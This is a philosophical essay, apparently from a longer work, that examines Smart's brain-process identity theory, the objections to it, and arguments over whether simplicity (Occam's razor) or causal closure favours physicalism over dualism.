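### Why Smart claimed identity

Neuroscientists can show that a certain brain process accompanies a certain sensation. Place, in *Identity Theories*, quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring as writing in 1933 that "a perfect correlation is identity". Smart disagreed, because a correlation holds between two different things. Detectives can correlate footprints with burglars, but nobody can correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes the burglar. If sensations merely accompany brain processes, they are something extra, and so are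 the laws that tie them to the brain.

He therefore claimed strict identity, with lightning as his model. Physicists discovered that a flash of lightning is an electrical discharge. They did not discover a discharge that produces a separate flash, in the way that a burglar produces a footprint. There is one event, which people can describe in two ways. (By "lightning" Smart meant the public event in the sky. He took the way it looks to an observer to be a brain process that the lightning causes.)

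An obvious objection is that people can talk about their aches while knowing nothing about their brains. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body, but he could still describe his sensations accurately. Smart answered that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People spoke of the Morning Star and the Evening Star before anyone knew that both were Venus, and they could not have discovered this by thinking about what the words meant. Similarly, aches could be brain processes even though "ache" does not mean "brain process". According to Place, philosophers had not taken the identity theory seriously before the 1950s because they assumed it required the two expressions to mean the same thing.

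Smart also called the identity contingent, meaning that it might have been false. Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, says that most identity theorists have dropped this claim since Saul Kripke's work in the early 1970s. If the Morning Star is Venus, it could not have been anything else, although astronomers needed observations to discover this. The same would be true of an ache if it is a brain process.

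Another objection is that a surgeon who opened the skull of someone with a yellowish-orange after-image would find nothing of that colour inside. Smart replied that the brain process is the *having* of an after-image, which need not be any colour, and he denied that the after-image exists. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article he compares after-images to the average plumber. We can say true things about the average plumber, but those statements are about actual plumbers.

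If sensations are brain processes, the world contains one fewer kind of thing. It also has fewer basic laws, because a thing needs no law to connect it to itself. The two reductions are separate. A dualist who thought that every match between brain and experience was a coincidence would need no more laws than Smart but would still believe in an extra kind of thing. Someone who believed in special laws for the behaviour of complex organisms might believe only in physical things but need more laws. Smart mentions both reductions, but he emphasizes the laws when he sums up.

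### The world made in 4004 BC

Smart closed with the case of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century English naturalist, to show that simplicity can rightly decide between theories that fit all the evidence. Gosse held that God created the earth about six thousand years ago with eroded cliffs, twisted layers of rock and fossils, exactly as if it had a much longer history. Smart considered a version without God, in which the universe began in 4004 BC with everything already in place, including the fossils. No fossil could count against this hypothesis, but no scientist would take it seriously, because it leaves millions of facts that we have to accept without explanation. For example, we could no longer explain the shape of a pterodactyl's bones by its descent from earlier animals. Smart thought that the dualist's psychophysical laws were just as hard to believe.

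The comparison with Gosse's hypothesis is a good reply to anyone who says that scientists choose theories only by whether they fit the observations. It is less convincing about sensations. Geologists reject the hypothesis because they have a better explanation of the bones, but the identity theory does not similarly explain why a particular brain process hurts. Smart can say that the pain and the process are one thing, so there is no link between them to explain, but a dualist will answer that their identity is the point in dispute.

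### Place's objection

Place, who had argued for the identity theory three years before Smart, replied to him in 1960. Place agreed with most of Smart's paper, but he thought the theory was an ordinary scientific hypothesis that did not need an argument from parsimony.

Place argued that we already have a test for whether two sets of observations concern the same event. We say that lightning *is* the motion of electric charges because that motion explains why we see and hear what we do on a stormy night. Explaining an event is not enough, since the movements of the sun and moon explain the tides but are separate from them. Place added that both sets of observations must refer to the same place and time. A brain process would pass this test if it explained why people report the sensations they do.

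Nobody had found such a process in 1960, but Place described what it would have to be like. It would take in only a small part of what was reaching the senses at any moment. It could also take forms that came from within the brain, as in dreams and mental images, and it would have the role in thinking and in coping with the world that sensations seem to have. He argued that if neuroscientists found it, they could rule out epiphenomenalism on the evidence, which nobody could ever do with Gosse's theory.

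Place admitted that dualists would do better to reject his test than to hope that neuroscientists would fail. Chalmers in effect rejected it by arguing that explaining functions does not explain experience. The test itself may also rely on a preference for economy. An epiphenomenalist can accept that a brain process explains every report of pain and still believe in a separate pain that explains nothing. One reason to say that there is only the brain process is that the separate pain is not needed to explain anything, which is very close to Occam's razor.

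### Is identity more economical?

Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim doubted that the identity theory was more economical than a theory of constant correlation. Brandt raised the objection in 1960, and the two later wrote together on the logic of the theory. If neuroscientists found a thousand types of sensation, each with its own type of brain process, a dualist would write a thousand lines of the form "whenever this process occurs, so does that sensation", and an identity theorist would write a thousand of the form "this process is that sensation". The lists would be equally long, and the same observations would support both.

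Identity theorists can answer that the identities they list are not laws. Once we know that Sikes is the burglar, we don't need a further fact to explain why Sikes is always where the burglar is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* quotes Feigl as saying that there is "only one reality which is represented in two different conceptual systems". This reduces the number of things that exist, but not what scientists have to find out or write down. The list of identities may also be very long. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that creatures with very different brains could probably all feel pain, in which case pain could not be a single type of brain process. An identity theorist who responds by identifying pain with a different brain process in each species has to add an identity to the list for each one.

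David Lewis's *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), which mentions Brandt's objection, avoided the problem by not appealing to economy. His example was a bicycle lock. For the lock to be unlocked is for it to be in whatever state is typically caused by setting the combination and lets the lock open when someone pulls gently. Inside the lock, that state is the alignment of a row of slotted discs. So the alignment is the lock's being unlocked, and we don't need Occam's razor to choose between one state and two. Lewis argued that an experience is likewise whatever state has certain typical causes and effects, and that if physics can explain all physical events, that state must be physical. His argument is stronger than Smart's for anyone who agrees that causes and effects define an ache, but dualists like Chalmers reject that definition.

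### Black's objection

The objection that worried Smart most came from the philosopher Max Black. If a pain and a brain process are one event, we still pick out that event in two ways, and it seems we must do so by two different features. Astronomers could discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star only because people recognised Venus by its appearance in the morning and, separately, by its appearance in the evening. We seem to recognise a pain by how it feels, and no physical description includes this feature. If the feature is a non-physical property, Smart has only replaced two events with one event that has both physical and non-physical properties. This view, property dualism, would bring back the psychophysical laws, which would now link the two kinds of property.

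Smart replied that people do not mention any such feature when they report sensations. Someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on like what goes on when they are awake, have their eyes open, and see an orange in good light. This description is "topic-neutral" because it leaves open whether that something is physical. Similarly, a person can truthfully say that someone is in the room without knowing that it is the doctor, or even what a doctor is.

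The reply works only if people can tell that two experiences are alike without being able to say in what respect. Smart was unsure whether they could. It seems that they sometimes can, since a person may notice that two wines taste alike without being able to describe the taste. But the person notices this by tasting them. Closer To Truth's *Smart's Topic-Neutral Identity* reports that critics object that the experiences have to be alike in how they feel, which is what Smart was trying not to mention. Chalmers makes a related objection, which Smart discusses in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. If "something is going on" covers everything in the body, it includes the heartbeat, but if it covers only experiences, the description is no longer neutral. Smart hoped to solve this by specifying what *typically* goes on when a person sees an orange, since the heart also beats at other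 times. This excludes the heartbeat, but it does not show that the remaining process has no felt property.

### Smart's later doubts

According to *Mind-Body Identity and Irreducible Properties*, Smart once gave up the identity theory, though not materialism, because he had difficulty answering objections of Black's kind. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, notes that by 1984 Smart had also "thought better of his appeal to simplicity". Feigl reported "second and third thoughts" about the identity theory in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967), a reissue of the essay from which Smart took the word "danglers". Feigl still found the basic idea of a single reality scientifically plausible.

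Smart defended the identity theory again in *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson* (2006), without giving up Occam's razor. He criticised the panpsychism of the philosopher Galen Strawson and still denied that experiences have any non-physical qualities. He called the topic-neutral idea "absolutely vital", because without it the identity theory would lead to property dualism. But he claimed less for his method than he had in 1959, when he wrote that parsimony and simplicity seemed to decide "overwhelmingly" for the brain-process theory. He now thought that conclusive arguments are rare in philosophy, and that people who disagree about the mind may end by "trading off plausibilities".

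## Why would a simpler theory of mind be more probable?

Smart needed simplicity to be a reason to think a theory true, not only a reason to like it. A simple theory is easier to remember and apply, but it can have those advantages and still be inaccurate. Huemer complains that philosophers usually appeal to simplicity without discussing why it should count, and rely at best on a comparison with science. In *Parsimony in philosophy* (2015), the philosopher of science Elliott Sober examines the view that philosophers should judge their theories by the criteria that natural scientists ought to use. If that view is right, we need to know why scientists are sometimes entitled to prefer simpler theories, and whether the same reason applies to theories of mind.

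### Silence and denial

Sober distinguishes two principles, both called Occam's razor. Under the razor of silence, we don't assert that an unneeded thing exists, while under the razor of denial, we assert that it does not exist.

Suppose a doctor is 80% confident that a feverish child has flu. This might consist of a 30% chance of flu with an ear infection and a 50% chance of flu without one. Whatever the split, "flu" cannot be less probable than "flu and an ear infection", because it covers both cases. Not mentioning the ear therefore never makes the diagnosis less probable. But "flu and no ear infection" is a stronger claim than "flu", and it could be less probable than "flu and an ear infection" if ear infections often follow flu in young children. The doctor needs to know something about ear infections to justify ruling one out.

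The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives examples of both razors from psychology. B. F. Skinner argued that psychologists could leave inner states out of their explanations of behaviour, but his method did not require him to deny that such states exist. C. Lloyd Morgan, who studied animal minds, held that we should deny an animal a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain what it does. He thought this followed from Darwin's theory of natural selection, not from simplicity alone.

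Mechanists need the razor of denial, which rules out whatever an explanation doesn't require. A neuroscientist who only stayed silent about such things would say that brain processes explain a person's behaviour and offer no opinion on whether the person's experience was something further. Many property dualists would agree. The mechanist adds that there is nothing further. Leaving a claim out of a theory can't make the theory less probable, but this doesn't support the mechanist's denial, which is itself an added claim.

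Some philosophers base the razor on modesty, since a person who claims less has less to be wrong about. Brenner, in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, discusses an objection by Uriah Kriegel, who argues that modesty supports only staying silent about extra entities, not denying them. Kriegel thinks silence is all scientists need, since a scientist who posits five entities does not deny that twenty-six others exist. Brenner replies that scientists often do deny things. Biologists who trace all known life to a common ancestor, for example, reject the idea of several separate origins, largely because it is needlessly complex. This is a fair reply, but biologists also reject separate origins for a more specific reason, because the traits all living things share would be a remarkable coincidence if they had arisen separately.

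In 2021, Giacomo Zanotti applied the point about modesty to the mind, arguing that modesty is the most promising reason for treating parsimony as evidence in metaphysics but does not ultimately favour physicalism over dualism. The example of the doctor suggests why. Both sides accept that there are brain processes and experiences. Dualists say that experiences are something more than brain processes and physicalists deny it, so both risk being wrong.

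Huemer agrees with an early suggestion of Sober's that this kind of reduction is not really a use of the razor. Smart believed in aches as firmly as any dualist did, so he was not removing anything from an agreed list of what exists. A physicalist can answer that dualists surely do add something, since they believe in a kind of property that physicalists deny. But the physicalist still needs a reason to think that denial is true.

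### Does the success of science support the razor?

Huemer examines four reasons for thinking that a theory's simplicity is evidence for it. One is that scientists have discovered a great deal, presumably because their methods tend to lead to the truth, and a preference for simplicity is central to those methods.

Defending Occam's razor by its past success may be circular. In *A Priori* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a hypothesis that the razor worked until 8 October 2007 and then stopped. This hypothesis fits every success up to that date. We reject it because it is needlessly complicated, so we are using the razor to defend the razor. Yudkowsky still accepts the razor. He thinks it works because we live in an orderly universe that has short explanations to find, though he does not know why the universe is like that.

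Brenner suspects that the record is also biased. Simple theories are easier to think of, so scientists have tested far more of them, and nobody knows how well the complicated theories that no one proposed would have done.

Even if the argument succeeds for science, Huemer does not think it extends to the mind. Philosophers have no comparable record of agreed results and successful predictions. We could still use the razor in philosophy if we knew that it worked in science for a reason that also holds in philosophy, but we cannot learn the reason from science's record alone.

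### Counting the possible theories

Another justification starts from the fact that theories have a minimum complexity but no maximum. An astronomer can posit no new planets, one, two, or any larger number. Suppose that each theory has a degree of complexity, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let *C*ᵢ be the claim that the true theory has degree *i*. The probabilities of these claims must add up to 1, which an endless series of positive numbers can do only if the numbers eventually shrink towards zero. The simplest example is P(*C*ᵢ) = 1/2ⁱ, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

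However, the probabilities do not have to shrink at every step. Someone could give the simplest theory a probability of 0.1, the next 0.6, the third 0.15, and each later theory half the probability of the one before it, and the total would still be 1. Huemer notes that such a peak looks arbitrary unless there is a reason for it.

He also argues that physicalism and dualism are not steps in an endless series. Their defenders are asking how experiences are related to physical states, not how many kinds of thing there are, and he counts only four main answers. Bradley (2017), in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, replies that the answers still differ over how many kinds of thing exist. If physicalists believe in one kind of substance and dualists in two, someone else could believe in three or four, and the series has no obvious end. Bradley may be right, but this does not help the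 physicalist much, because the limit forces the probabilities down only somewhere far along the series, and physicalism and dualism are its first two steps.

A third justification, which Huemer calls numerousness, is that there are fewer simple theories than complex ones, so each simple theory gets a larger share of the probability. It does not assume that the world is more likely to be simple. Suppose the world is equally likely to be simple or complex, and that there are three simple theories and five complex ones. If the theories within each group share its probability equally, each simple theory gets 1/6 and each complex theory gets 1/10.

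Huemer applied this reasoning to the mind and found that it would favor dualism over physicalism. He counted at least three theories with a single kind of thing (physicalism, idealism, and neutral monism, on which the one basic kind is neither mental nor physical) and only one with two kinds, dualism. He did not conclude that dualism was more probable, because he thought the grouping was too arbitrary to support any conclusion.

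Bradley replies that Huemer counted only the theories that philosophers currently take seriously, and that before looking at any evidence, we should allow for kinds of substance that nobody now believes in. With *n* possible kinds, there are *n* theories that posit exactly one of them and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 that posit exactly two. If each group starts with half of the probability, the shares are as follows.

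| Possible kinds of substance | One-kind theories | Two-kind theories | Probability of each one-kind theory | Probability of each two-kind theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/20 |

Bradley suggests further kinds, including biological substances, chemical substances, numbers, angels and Greek gods. With five kinds, physicalism starts out twice as probable as the dualism of mind and matter. But with *n* kinds the ratio is (*n* − 1)/2, so it depends entirely on how many kinds we think of. With 21 kinds, physicalism would be ten times as probable as dualism, and with only mind and matter, dualism would be twice as probable as physicalism. It is hard to believe that physicalism becomes more probable relative to dualism whenever someone thinks of another kind. Bradley shows that the argument can apply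 to philosophy, but it does not give a definite ratio between the probabilities of physicalism and dualism.

### The lamp and the computer

Huemer thinks the most promising justification is based on likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. A simple theory usually fits fewer possible observations than a complex one, so observations that do fit it support it more strongly.

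He illustrates this with curves. The equation *y* = *A* + *Bx* describes a straight line, and *y* = *A* + *Bx* + *Cx*² (with *C* not zero) describes a parabola. By choosing *A*, *B* and *C*, we can make a parabola pass through any three points with different values of *x*, or as near to them as we like. Almost no set of three points lies on a straight line. If a scientist measures three points and they lie on a line, the line hypothesis has passed a test that it could easily have failed and that the parabola hypothesis could not have failed.

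*A*, *B* and *C* are adjustable parameters, and a theory that posits more things usually has more parameters. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by positing an unseen planet, whose mass and orbit he could adjust. With 83 unseen planets, he would have had 166 parameters to adjust and could have explained almost any irregularity.

If your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment, either the power has failed, or the bulb has burned out and the computer has crashed. The power failure is the simpler explanation, and almost anyone would bet on it. Two independent failures could have happened at any two times, so it would be a great coincidence if they happened together. Six months contain about 260,000 minutes, so even if both devices were bound to fail at random times in that period, the chance that they would fail within the same minute is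 very small.

Suppose you leave both devices on and go away for six months. When you come back, both are off. A power failure is still the simpler hypothesis, but it is no longer the more probable one. Power failures are usually short, so one would have to be happening just as you came home. Suppose the power is off for four hours in an average six months, or roughly 0.1% of the time, and each device has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down in that period. The chance that both have broken down is then 1%, roughly ten times the chance of arriving during a power failure.

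Huemer argues that simplicity is irrelevant in the second case, not just outweighed. Once we have worked out how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis, it would be strange to count the simplicity of the power failure hypothesis as a further reason to believe it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly says that inferring a common cause from a correlation is often reasonable, but that the justification usually depends on facts about the case. In the case of the lamp, we know that household appliances share a power supply and that bulbs and computers seldom fail together by chance.

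Few dualists think a brain process and a pain reliably occur together by coincidence, since they posit laws that connect the two. So the mind differs from the first case, though it may look similar because one event seems simpler than two. A better comparison is someone who says the lamp is wired to the computer, so that one always goes off with the other. This person posits something extra, but expects the devices to go off together just as confidently as someone who blames the power supply. We would have to look for a wire to decide between the two explanations.

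### Why Huemer thinks physicalists gain nothing

Dualists can adjust their theory in many ways. Whatever pattern of brain activity neuroscientists found to accompany pain, a dualist could posit a law linking pain to that pattern. Dualism as such is compatible with any psychophysical laws, so almost no correlation that neuroscientists might find would be evidence against it.

Huemer's main objection is that physicalists have just as much freedom, because they can identify pain with whichever pattern the neuroscientists find. If pain turns out to go with different patterns in humans and octopuses, physicalists can say that different physical states can each be a pain, as most of them already do. They are committed to supervenience, the thesis that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. In practice nobody could show that this thesis is false, because nobody could verify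 that two people were in exactly the same physical state. Even if two people seemed to be in the same state, a physicalist could posit a physical difference that no one had yet detected.

Huemer has two answers to the objection that physicalism does take a risk, because neuroscientists might find brain events that have no physical cause. First, physicalists do not limit the physical to what is in today's textbooks, so they could posit an unknown physical cause for these events. Second, even if physicalism does take this risk, it gains no support until its prediction that all brain events have physical causes has been tested. Nobody has yet traced the complete physical causes of everything that happens in a brain, so he thinks the prediction remains untested.

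### Bradley's calculation

Bradley thinks these answers demand too much, because physicalism can gain support without being refutable. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another whenever it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. This can hold even when the absence of that evidence would not refute either hypothesis.

He applies this to causal closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, or physical causes that fix its chances. Physicalists have to accept closure. Some dualists accept it and others do not, so closure is less probable on dualism as a whole. Whether the evidence supports closure is a further question, but if it does, we can calculate the effect with Bayes' theorem. Suppose physicalism and dualism start with a probability of 0.5 each, and that closure is certain on physicalism and has a probability of 0.4 on dualism.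 Once we learn that closure is true, the probability of physicalism becomes

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71.

So physicalism rises from 50% to about 71%, and dualism falls to about 29%. If scientists can establish only that the physical world *appears* closed, the effect is a little weaker, because appearances can mislead. For example, if apparent closure has a probability of 0.9 under physicalism and 0.5 under dualism, physicalism rises to about 64%. Bradley thinks apparent closure is evidence we already have. He adds that whether simplicity can count in philosophy does not depend on whether anyone has gathered that evidence.

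The figure of 0.4 is only an example. It represents the share of dualism's initial probability that belongs to versions that imply closure, while the rest belongs to versions that imply closure fails. Separating the two groups shows where the physicalist's gain comes from.

| Hypothesis | Initial probability | Probability of closure if it is true | Probability after learning closure |
|---|---|---|---|
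| Physicalism | 50% | 1 | 71% |
| Dualism that respects closure | 20% | 1 | 29% |
| Dualism that violates closure | 30% | 0 | 0% |

Closure rules out views like Descartes's, and their probability goes to the remaining views in proportion to what each already had. Physicalism was two and a half times as probable as dualism that is compatible with closure, and it still is. The evidence therefore supports both equally, even though it counts against dualism as a whole. Bradley compares this to learning that Bob has a furry pet, which makes it more likely that he has a dog but less likely that he has a Peruvian hairless dog.

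Physicalism's gain in probability therefore depends on which forms of dualism were considered at the start. Suppose someone had never taken Descartes's view seriously and had assigned dualism's whole 50% to versions that include closure. Closure would then be certain on both hypotheses, and learning that it was true would leave physicalism at 50%, as Bradley acknowledges. Smart was arguing against the epiphenomenalist, who accepts closure, so Bradley's calculation doesn't support his argument.

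### Can the correlations count as well?

Bradley argues that the correlations between brain states and experiences also support physicalism, and that Huemer looked at the wrong evidence. Physicalists could not so easily have accepted a lack of any correlation, though they may have been able to accept any particular one. Type physicalism identifies each type of experience with a type of physical state, so every type of experience must correlate with a physical type. If dualism were true, there might have been no such pattern. Type physicalism is therefore supported by the fact that pain reliably correlates with some brain state, whichever state that is.

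It is tempting to treat this as a second gain on top of the first. Suppose the correlations are certain on physicalism and have a probability of 0.5 on dualism. Multiplying the two figures for dualism gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and physicalism would rise from 50% to 83%. But we may multiply like this only if, for a dualist, learning that closure is true makes no difference to how likely the correlations are. In fact it makes a large difference. The correct figure is

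P(closure and correlations | dualism) = P(closure | dualism) × P(correlations | dualism and closure).

Most dualists whose views are consistent with closure believe in strict psychophysical laws. An epiphenomenalist, for example, expects the correlations as confidently as Smart did. Dualists who might have expected a looser connection mainly believe that souls act independently of the brain, which closure already rules out. If the remaining dualists regard the correlations as certain, the product is 0.4 × 1 and the probability of physicalism stays at 71%. If they give the correlations a probability of 0.9, the probability of physicalism rises only to about 74%.

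Another difficulty is that this argument supports type physicalism, which is a stronger thesis than physicalism and which most physicalists reject for reasons like Putnam's. A physicalist who uses the argument to claim support from the correlations must start with the stronger thesis's lower probability. Bradley offers a parallel argument from supervenience for physicalists who reject type physicalism. But supervenience covers every possible pair of physically identical people, and Huemer's point that nobody could check even one such pair still applies.

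### Measuring simplicity in bits

A different approach builds the preference for simplicity into the initial, or prior, probabilities. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the observations, and giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. If we wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular *n*-bit program would be 1/2ⁿ. So a theory that needs *k* more bits than its rival has a prior probability smaller by a factor of 2ᵏ.

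Ten extra bits in a theory's description divide its prior probability by 1,024, and twenty divide it by about a million. Even eight bits, the size of a single letter in an ordinary text file, divide it by 256. On the description-length approach, simplicity can therefore outweigh a great deal of evidence. If dualism needed ten more bits than physicalism and both fitted the evidence equally well, physicalism would be about 99.9% probable, assuming one of the two was true. *Tiebreaker* (Pollack, 2008) discusses the materialist philosopher William Lycan's much weaker view that parsimony only breaks ties once nearly everything else is equal.

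Much therefore depends on whether dualism really is longer. Brandt and Kim's lists of laws and identities each have a thousand lines. If it took 100 bits to specify the brain process in each line, both lists would take 100,000 bits. They would differ only in whether the lines used "goes with" or "is", which takes perhaps one bit to state for the whole list.

Replacing the list with a general rule also leaves the two theories equally simple, because each side can use any shortening the other finds. A functionalist might say that pain is whatever state plays a certain role, and a dualist could then say that whatever plays that role is *accompanied* by pain.

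A better reply for the physicalist is that the identities do not belong in the program. A program that generates all the molecules in the world has already generated the water, so it needs no extra line stating that water is H₂O. Likewise, the physicalist will say, a program that generates every brain process has already generated every pain. The dualist's program does need more lines, because it has to produce something that the physics did not.

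This reply is right if pains are brain processes, but that is what the argument was supposed to establish. The dualist will say that someone could read the physical program's whole output without learning what pain is like, or even that it exists. On this view, a program that leaves out experiences has not generated all the observations. If a theory has to generate only the movements of matter, including people's speech, then psychophysical laws are unnecessary code and the penalty applies in full. If it also has to specify experiences, each side needs a list matching brain processes to experiences, and the two lists are equally long. Whether dualism's penalty is one bit or 100,000 bits also depends on which of these a theory has to generate.

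The length of a program also depends on the language we write it in. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether some version of Chalmers's dualism would really be less parsimonious than physicalism, and how people could agree on a way to compare the size of such hypotheses. The choice of language matters little for long programs and plentiful data. But a language with a short built-in term for experience could express a compact psychophysical law in very few bits, and since each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, small differences would matter.

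### Akaike's criterion and Smart's argument

Sober's work draws on a method from statistics. Velasco, reviewing Sober's book on the razor, describes two main justifications of parsimony. One is the argument from likelihood. The other is that a model with fewer adjustable parameters is less likely to overfit, which means matching chance patterns in old data so closely that it predicts new data badly.

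In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to balance these considerations. His criterion is usually written as

AIC = 2*m* − 2 ln *L*,

where *m* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability of the data when the parameters have their best-fitting values. A lower score is better. An extra parameter costs two points, and it is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that.

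In 1996 Sober considered whether this method could also help to choose between theories that make the same predictions, with Smart's argument as one of his examples. A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose a researcher wants to predict how fast people pull their hands away from a hot plate. One model uses activity in part of the brain. Another adds the intensity of the person's pain as a separate influence on the arm. If the activity and the pain always rise and fall in exact proportion, the extra term cannot improve the fit, so the second model scores two points worse. This counts against a dualist who insists that pain has a separate influence, but it does not show that pain and brain activity are the same thing.

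Smart's opponent, the epiphenomenalist, thinks pain has no influence on the arm, and so would use the simpler model. Suppose the researcher wants to predict the pain from the brain activity, with an equation such as *pain* = *a* + *b* × *activity*. The epiphenomenalist takes this as a law linking two things, while Smart takes it as a relation between two measurements of one thing. Both use the same equation with the same two parameters, so they get the same score.

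Akaike's criterion also measures predictive accuracy, not truth. With little data, a model known to be too simple may predict better than a realistic one. In *Sober as a Judge* (2016), Gordon Belot raises worries about defending parsimony by how such methods behave as data accumulate. Smart's argument faces a more immediate problem, because no amount of data can distinguish two theories that predict the same result for every measurement.

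Sober accepts some uses of simplicity in philosophy. But Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, quotes him as saying "I often raise an eyebrow" at philosophical arguments from parsimony that have no connection to the scientific ones he can justify.

### Is philosophy a special case?

Brenner knows of no good argument that simplicity is a guide to truth, even in science, apart from the trivial one that a claim is at least as probable as the same claim with something added. He suspects that we are entitled to rely on simplicity without an argument, and that if we stopped, we would have to doubt a great deal, including the existence of other minds. He thinks that if we rely on it in science, it is arbitrary to refuse to do so in metaphysics unless we can point to a relevant difference.

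Brenner considers several proposed differences between science and philosophy and rejects them. One is that scientists test their theories before comparing them for simplicity, whereas philosophers usually cannot. Brenner answers that testing never reduces the possible theories to a manageable number, since infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data. And if simplicity could not help us choose between untested theories, it is unclear why it would help once they had passed a test. He also thinks Huemer's objections would count against appeals to simplicity in science too. In his view, the four justifications are not good arguments even for science, so it is no surprise that they fail for theories of mind.

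This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that simplicity works in science but fails in philosophy as a matter of principle. Huemer's lamp example suggests a better distinction. Both versions of the example concern ordinary empirical hypotheses, but simplicity matters only in the version where the simpler hypothesis made a sharper prediction that came true. Applying the same test to metaphysics is fair. Physicalism passes it against Descartes if the physical world is causally closed, but has not yet passed it against epiphenomenalism.

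Arroyo and Morganti (2025) question the step from science to metaphysics more generally. In *Naturalistic Metaphysics and the Parity Thesis*, they argue against the philosopher Nina Emery that realism about scientific theories does not commit anyone to realism about metaphysical ones. If they are right, physicists' success with simple theories of matter would not by itself justify Smart in accepting a simple theory of sensations.

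People who accept the razor also disagree about which things it should count. Some philosophers have proposed that only fundamental things should count against a theory, so that someone who already believes in atoms could add tables without making their theory worse by the razor. Baron and Tallant (2018), in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*, oppose this change. It would help physicalists who think that experiences depend on brain processes without being identical to them. Experiences would not count against their theory, however many there were, while every basic law would still count against a property dualist's. Under the traditional razor, experiences count as an extra kind of thing in these physicalists' theory too, and only an identity theory like Smart's has the full advantage in simplicity.

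Lange is more hopeful about simplicity in philosophy. He argues that Huemer and Sober considered only disputes about what exists, and that simplicity can legitimately matter when philosophers try to make sense of a human practice. For example, tracing every kind of explanation to a single source may count in favour of an account of scientific explanation. This defence does not directly apply to the dispute between dualists and physicalists, which is about what exists. But Lange notes that some topics, such as what makes something a law of nature, involve both kinds of inquiry, so he thinks simplicity may turn out to matter in disputes about what exists as well.

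Lange does not think simplicity always counts in a theory's favour. He cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon's remark that in anthropology and sociology a very simple hypothesis may be implausible because it is probably an oversimplification. Researchers in those fields have learned to expect many causes, whereas physicists have learned to expect simple basic laws. Smart relied on what physicists have learned when he said he could not believe in a basic law about billions of neurons. This reason for doubting such a law does not depend on any general principle of parsimony. Its strength depends on whether past discoveries in physics should shape our expectations about conscious experience.

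## Does anything non-physical act in the brain?

Smart based his doubts about dualism on what physicists had learned about basic laws, but many later physicalists rely instead on what scientists have learned about causes. When a thirsty person reaches for a glass of water, activity in the brain produces nerve signals, which make muscle fibres contract and move the arm. If every stage has a complete physical cause, it is hard to see what a non-physical thirst could contribute.

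### The causal argument

The philosopher David Papineau gave this argument its best-known form, which *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* sets out in four steps:

1. All physical events have complete physical causes, which either guarantee them or fix their chances.
2. All mental events have physical effects.
3. The physical effects of mental causes are not all caused twice over.
4. So mental events are identical with physical events.

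The first step is causal closure, which counts against dualists only if they deny it. We can also express it as a claim about probability. Let *B* be the complete physical state of a person's brain and surroundings, *M* the person's state of mind at that moment, and *E* some physical event immediately afterwards. Closure then implies that

P(*E* | *B* and *M*) = P(*E* | *B*).

Someone who knew everything physical about a person's brain could not predict its next state any better by also learning what the person felt. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, points out that this does not imply that everything is physical, because a non-physical realm could exist as long as it made no difference to physical events.

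The third step rules out a kind of double causation. A bullet and a bolt of lightning might strike a man at the same instant, each enough to kill him. Such coincidences are possible, but if every voluntary movement had a complete physical cause and a separate mental one, something would have to coordinate the two, and Papineau sees no plausible mechanism for that. Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, adds that double causes are easy to exclude if we assume that nature is simple. So the causal argument still needs a little of Occam's razor, but only to exclude duplicate causes.

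Physicalists who agree with Putnam that different kinds of brain can share a mental state hold that a decision and the brain activity that realises it both cause the movement. They say the two causes are not independent, because the activity guarantees the decision. Papineau accepts this kind of double causation. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that it still gives the movement one more cause than it needs.

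### How scientists came to accept closure

Descartes believed that the total "quantity of motion", roughly size multiplied by speed, never changes. This left room for a soul to steer particles in the brain without speeding them up or slowing them down. Leibniz saw that momentum is also conserved in each direction. If a particle of mass *m* and speed *v* turns from east to north, *mv* and *mv*² stay the same, but its eastward momentum falls from *mv* to zero and its northward momentum rises from zero to *mv*. The momentum of some other body has to change by the opposite amount.

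In Leibniz's physics, bodies affect one another only by collision, and their earlier motions determine their later ones. From this he concluded that souls do not move bodies. He also thought it obvious that minds are not physical, so he supposed that God had arranged minds and bodies to run in parallel without affecting each other.

Isaac Newton reopened the question by allowing forces, such as gravity, that act without collisions, and by leaving the list of forces open. His followers added magnetic, chemical, vital and mental forces. Pitts (2020), in *Conservation of Energy*, quotes a draft in which Newton mentions "the power of life and Will by which animals move their bodies". Leonhard Euler, the leading physicist of the mid-eighteenth century, also believed that minds act on bodies.

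By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had concluded that the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. Hermann von Helmholtz used this principle to argue against the life force. As Driesch later recounted the argument, if a life force could suspend a body's weight, the body could rise without using energy and then do work as it fell. A body of mass *m* lifted to a height *h* would yield *mgh* of energy from nothing each time, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

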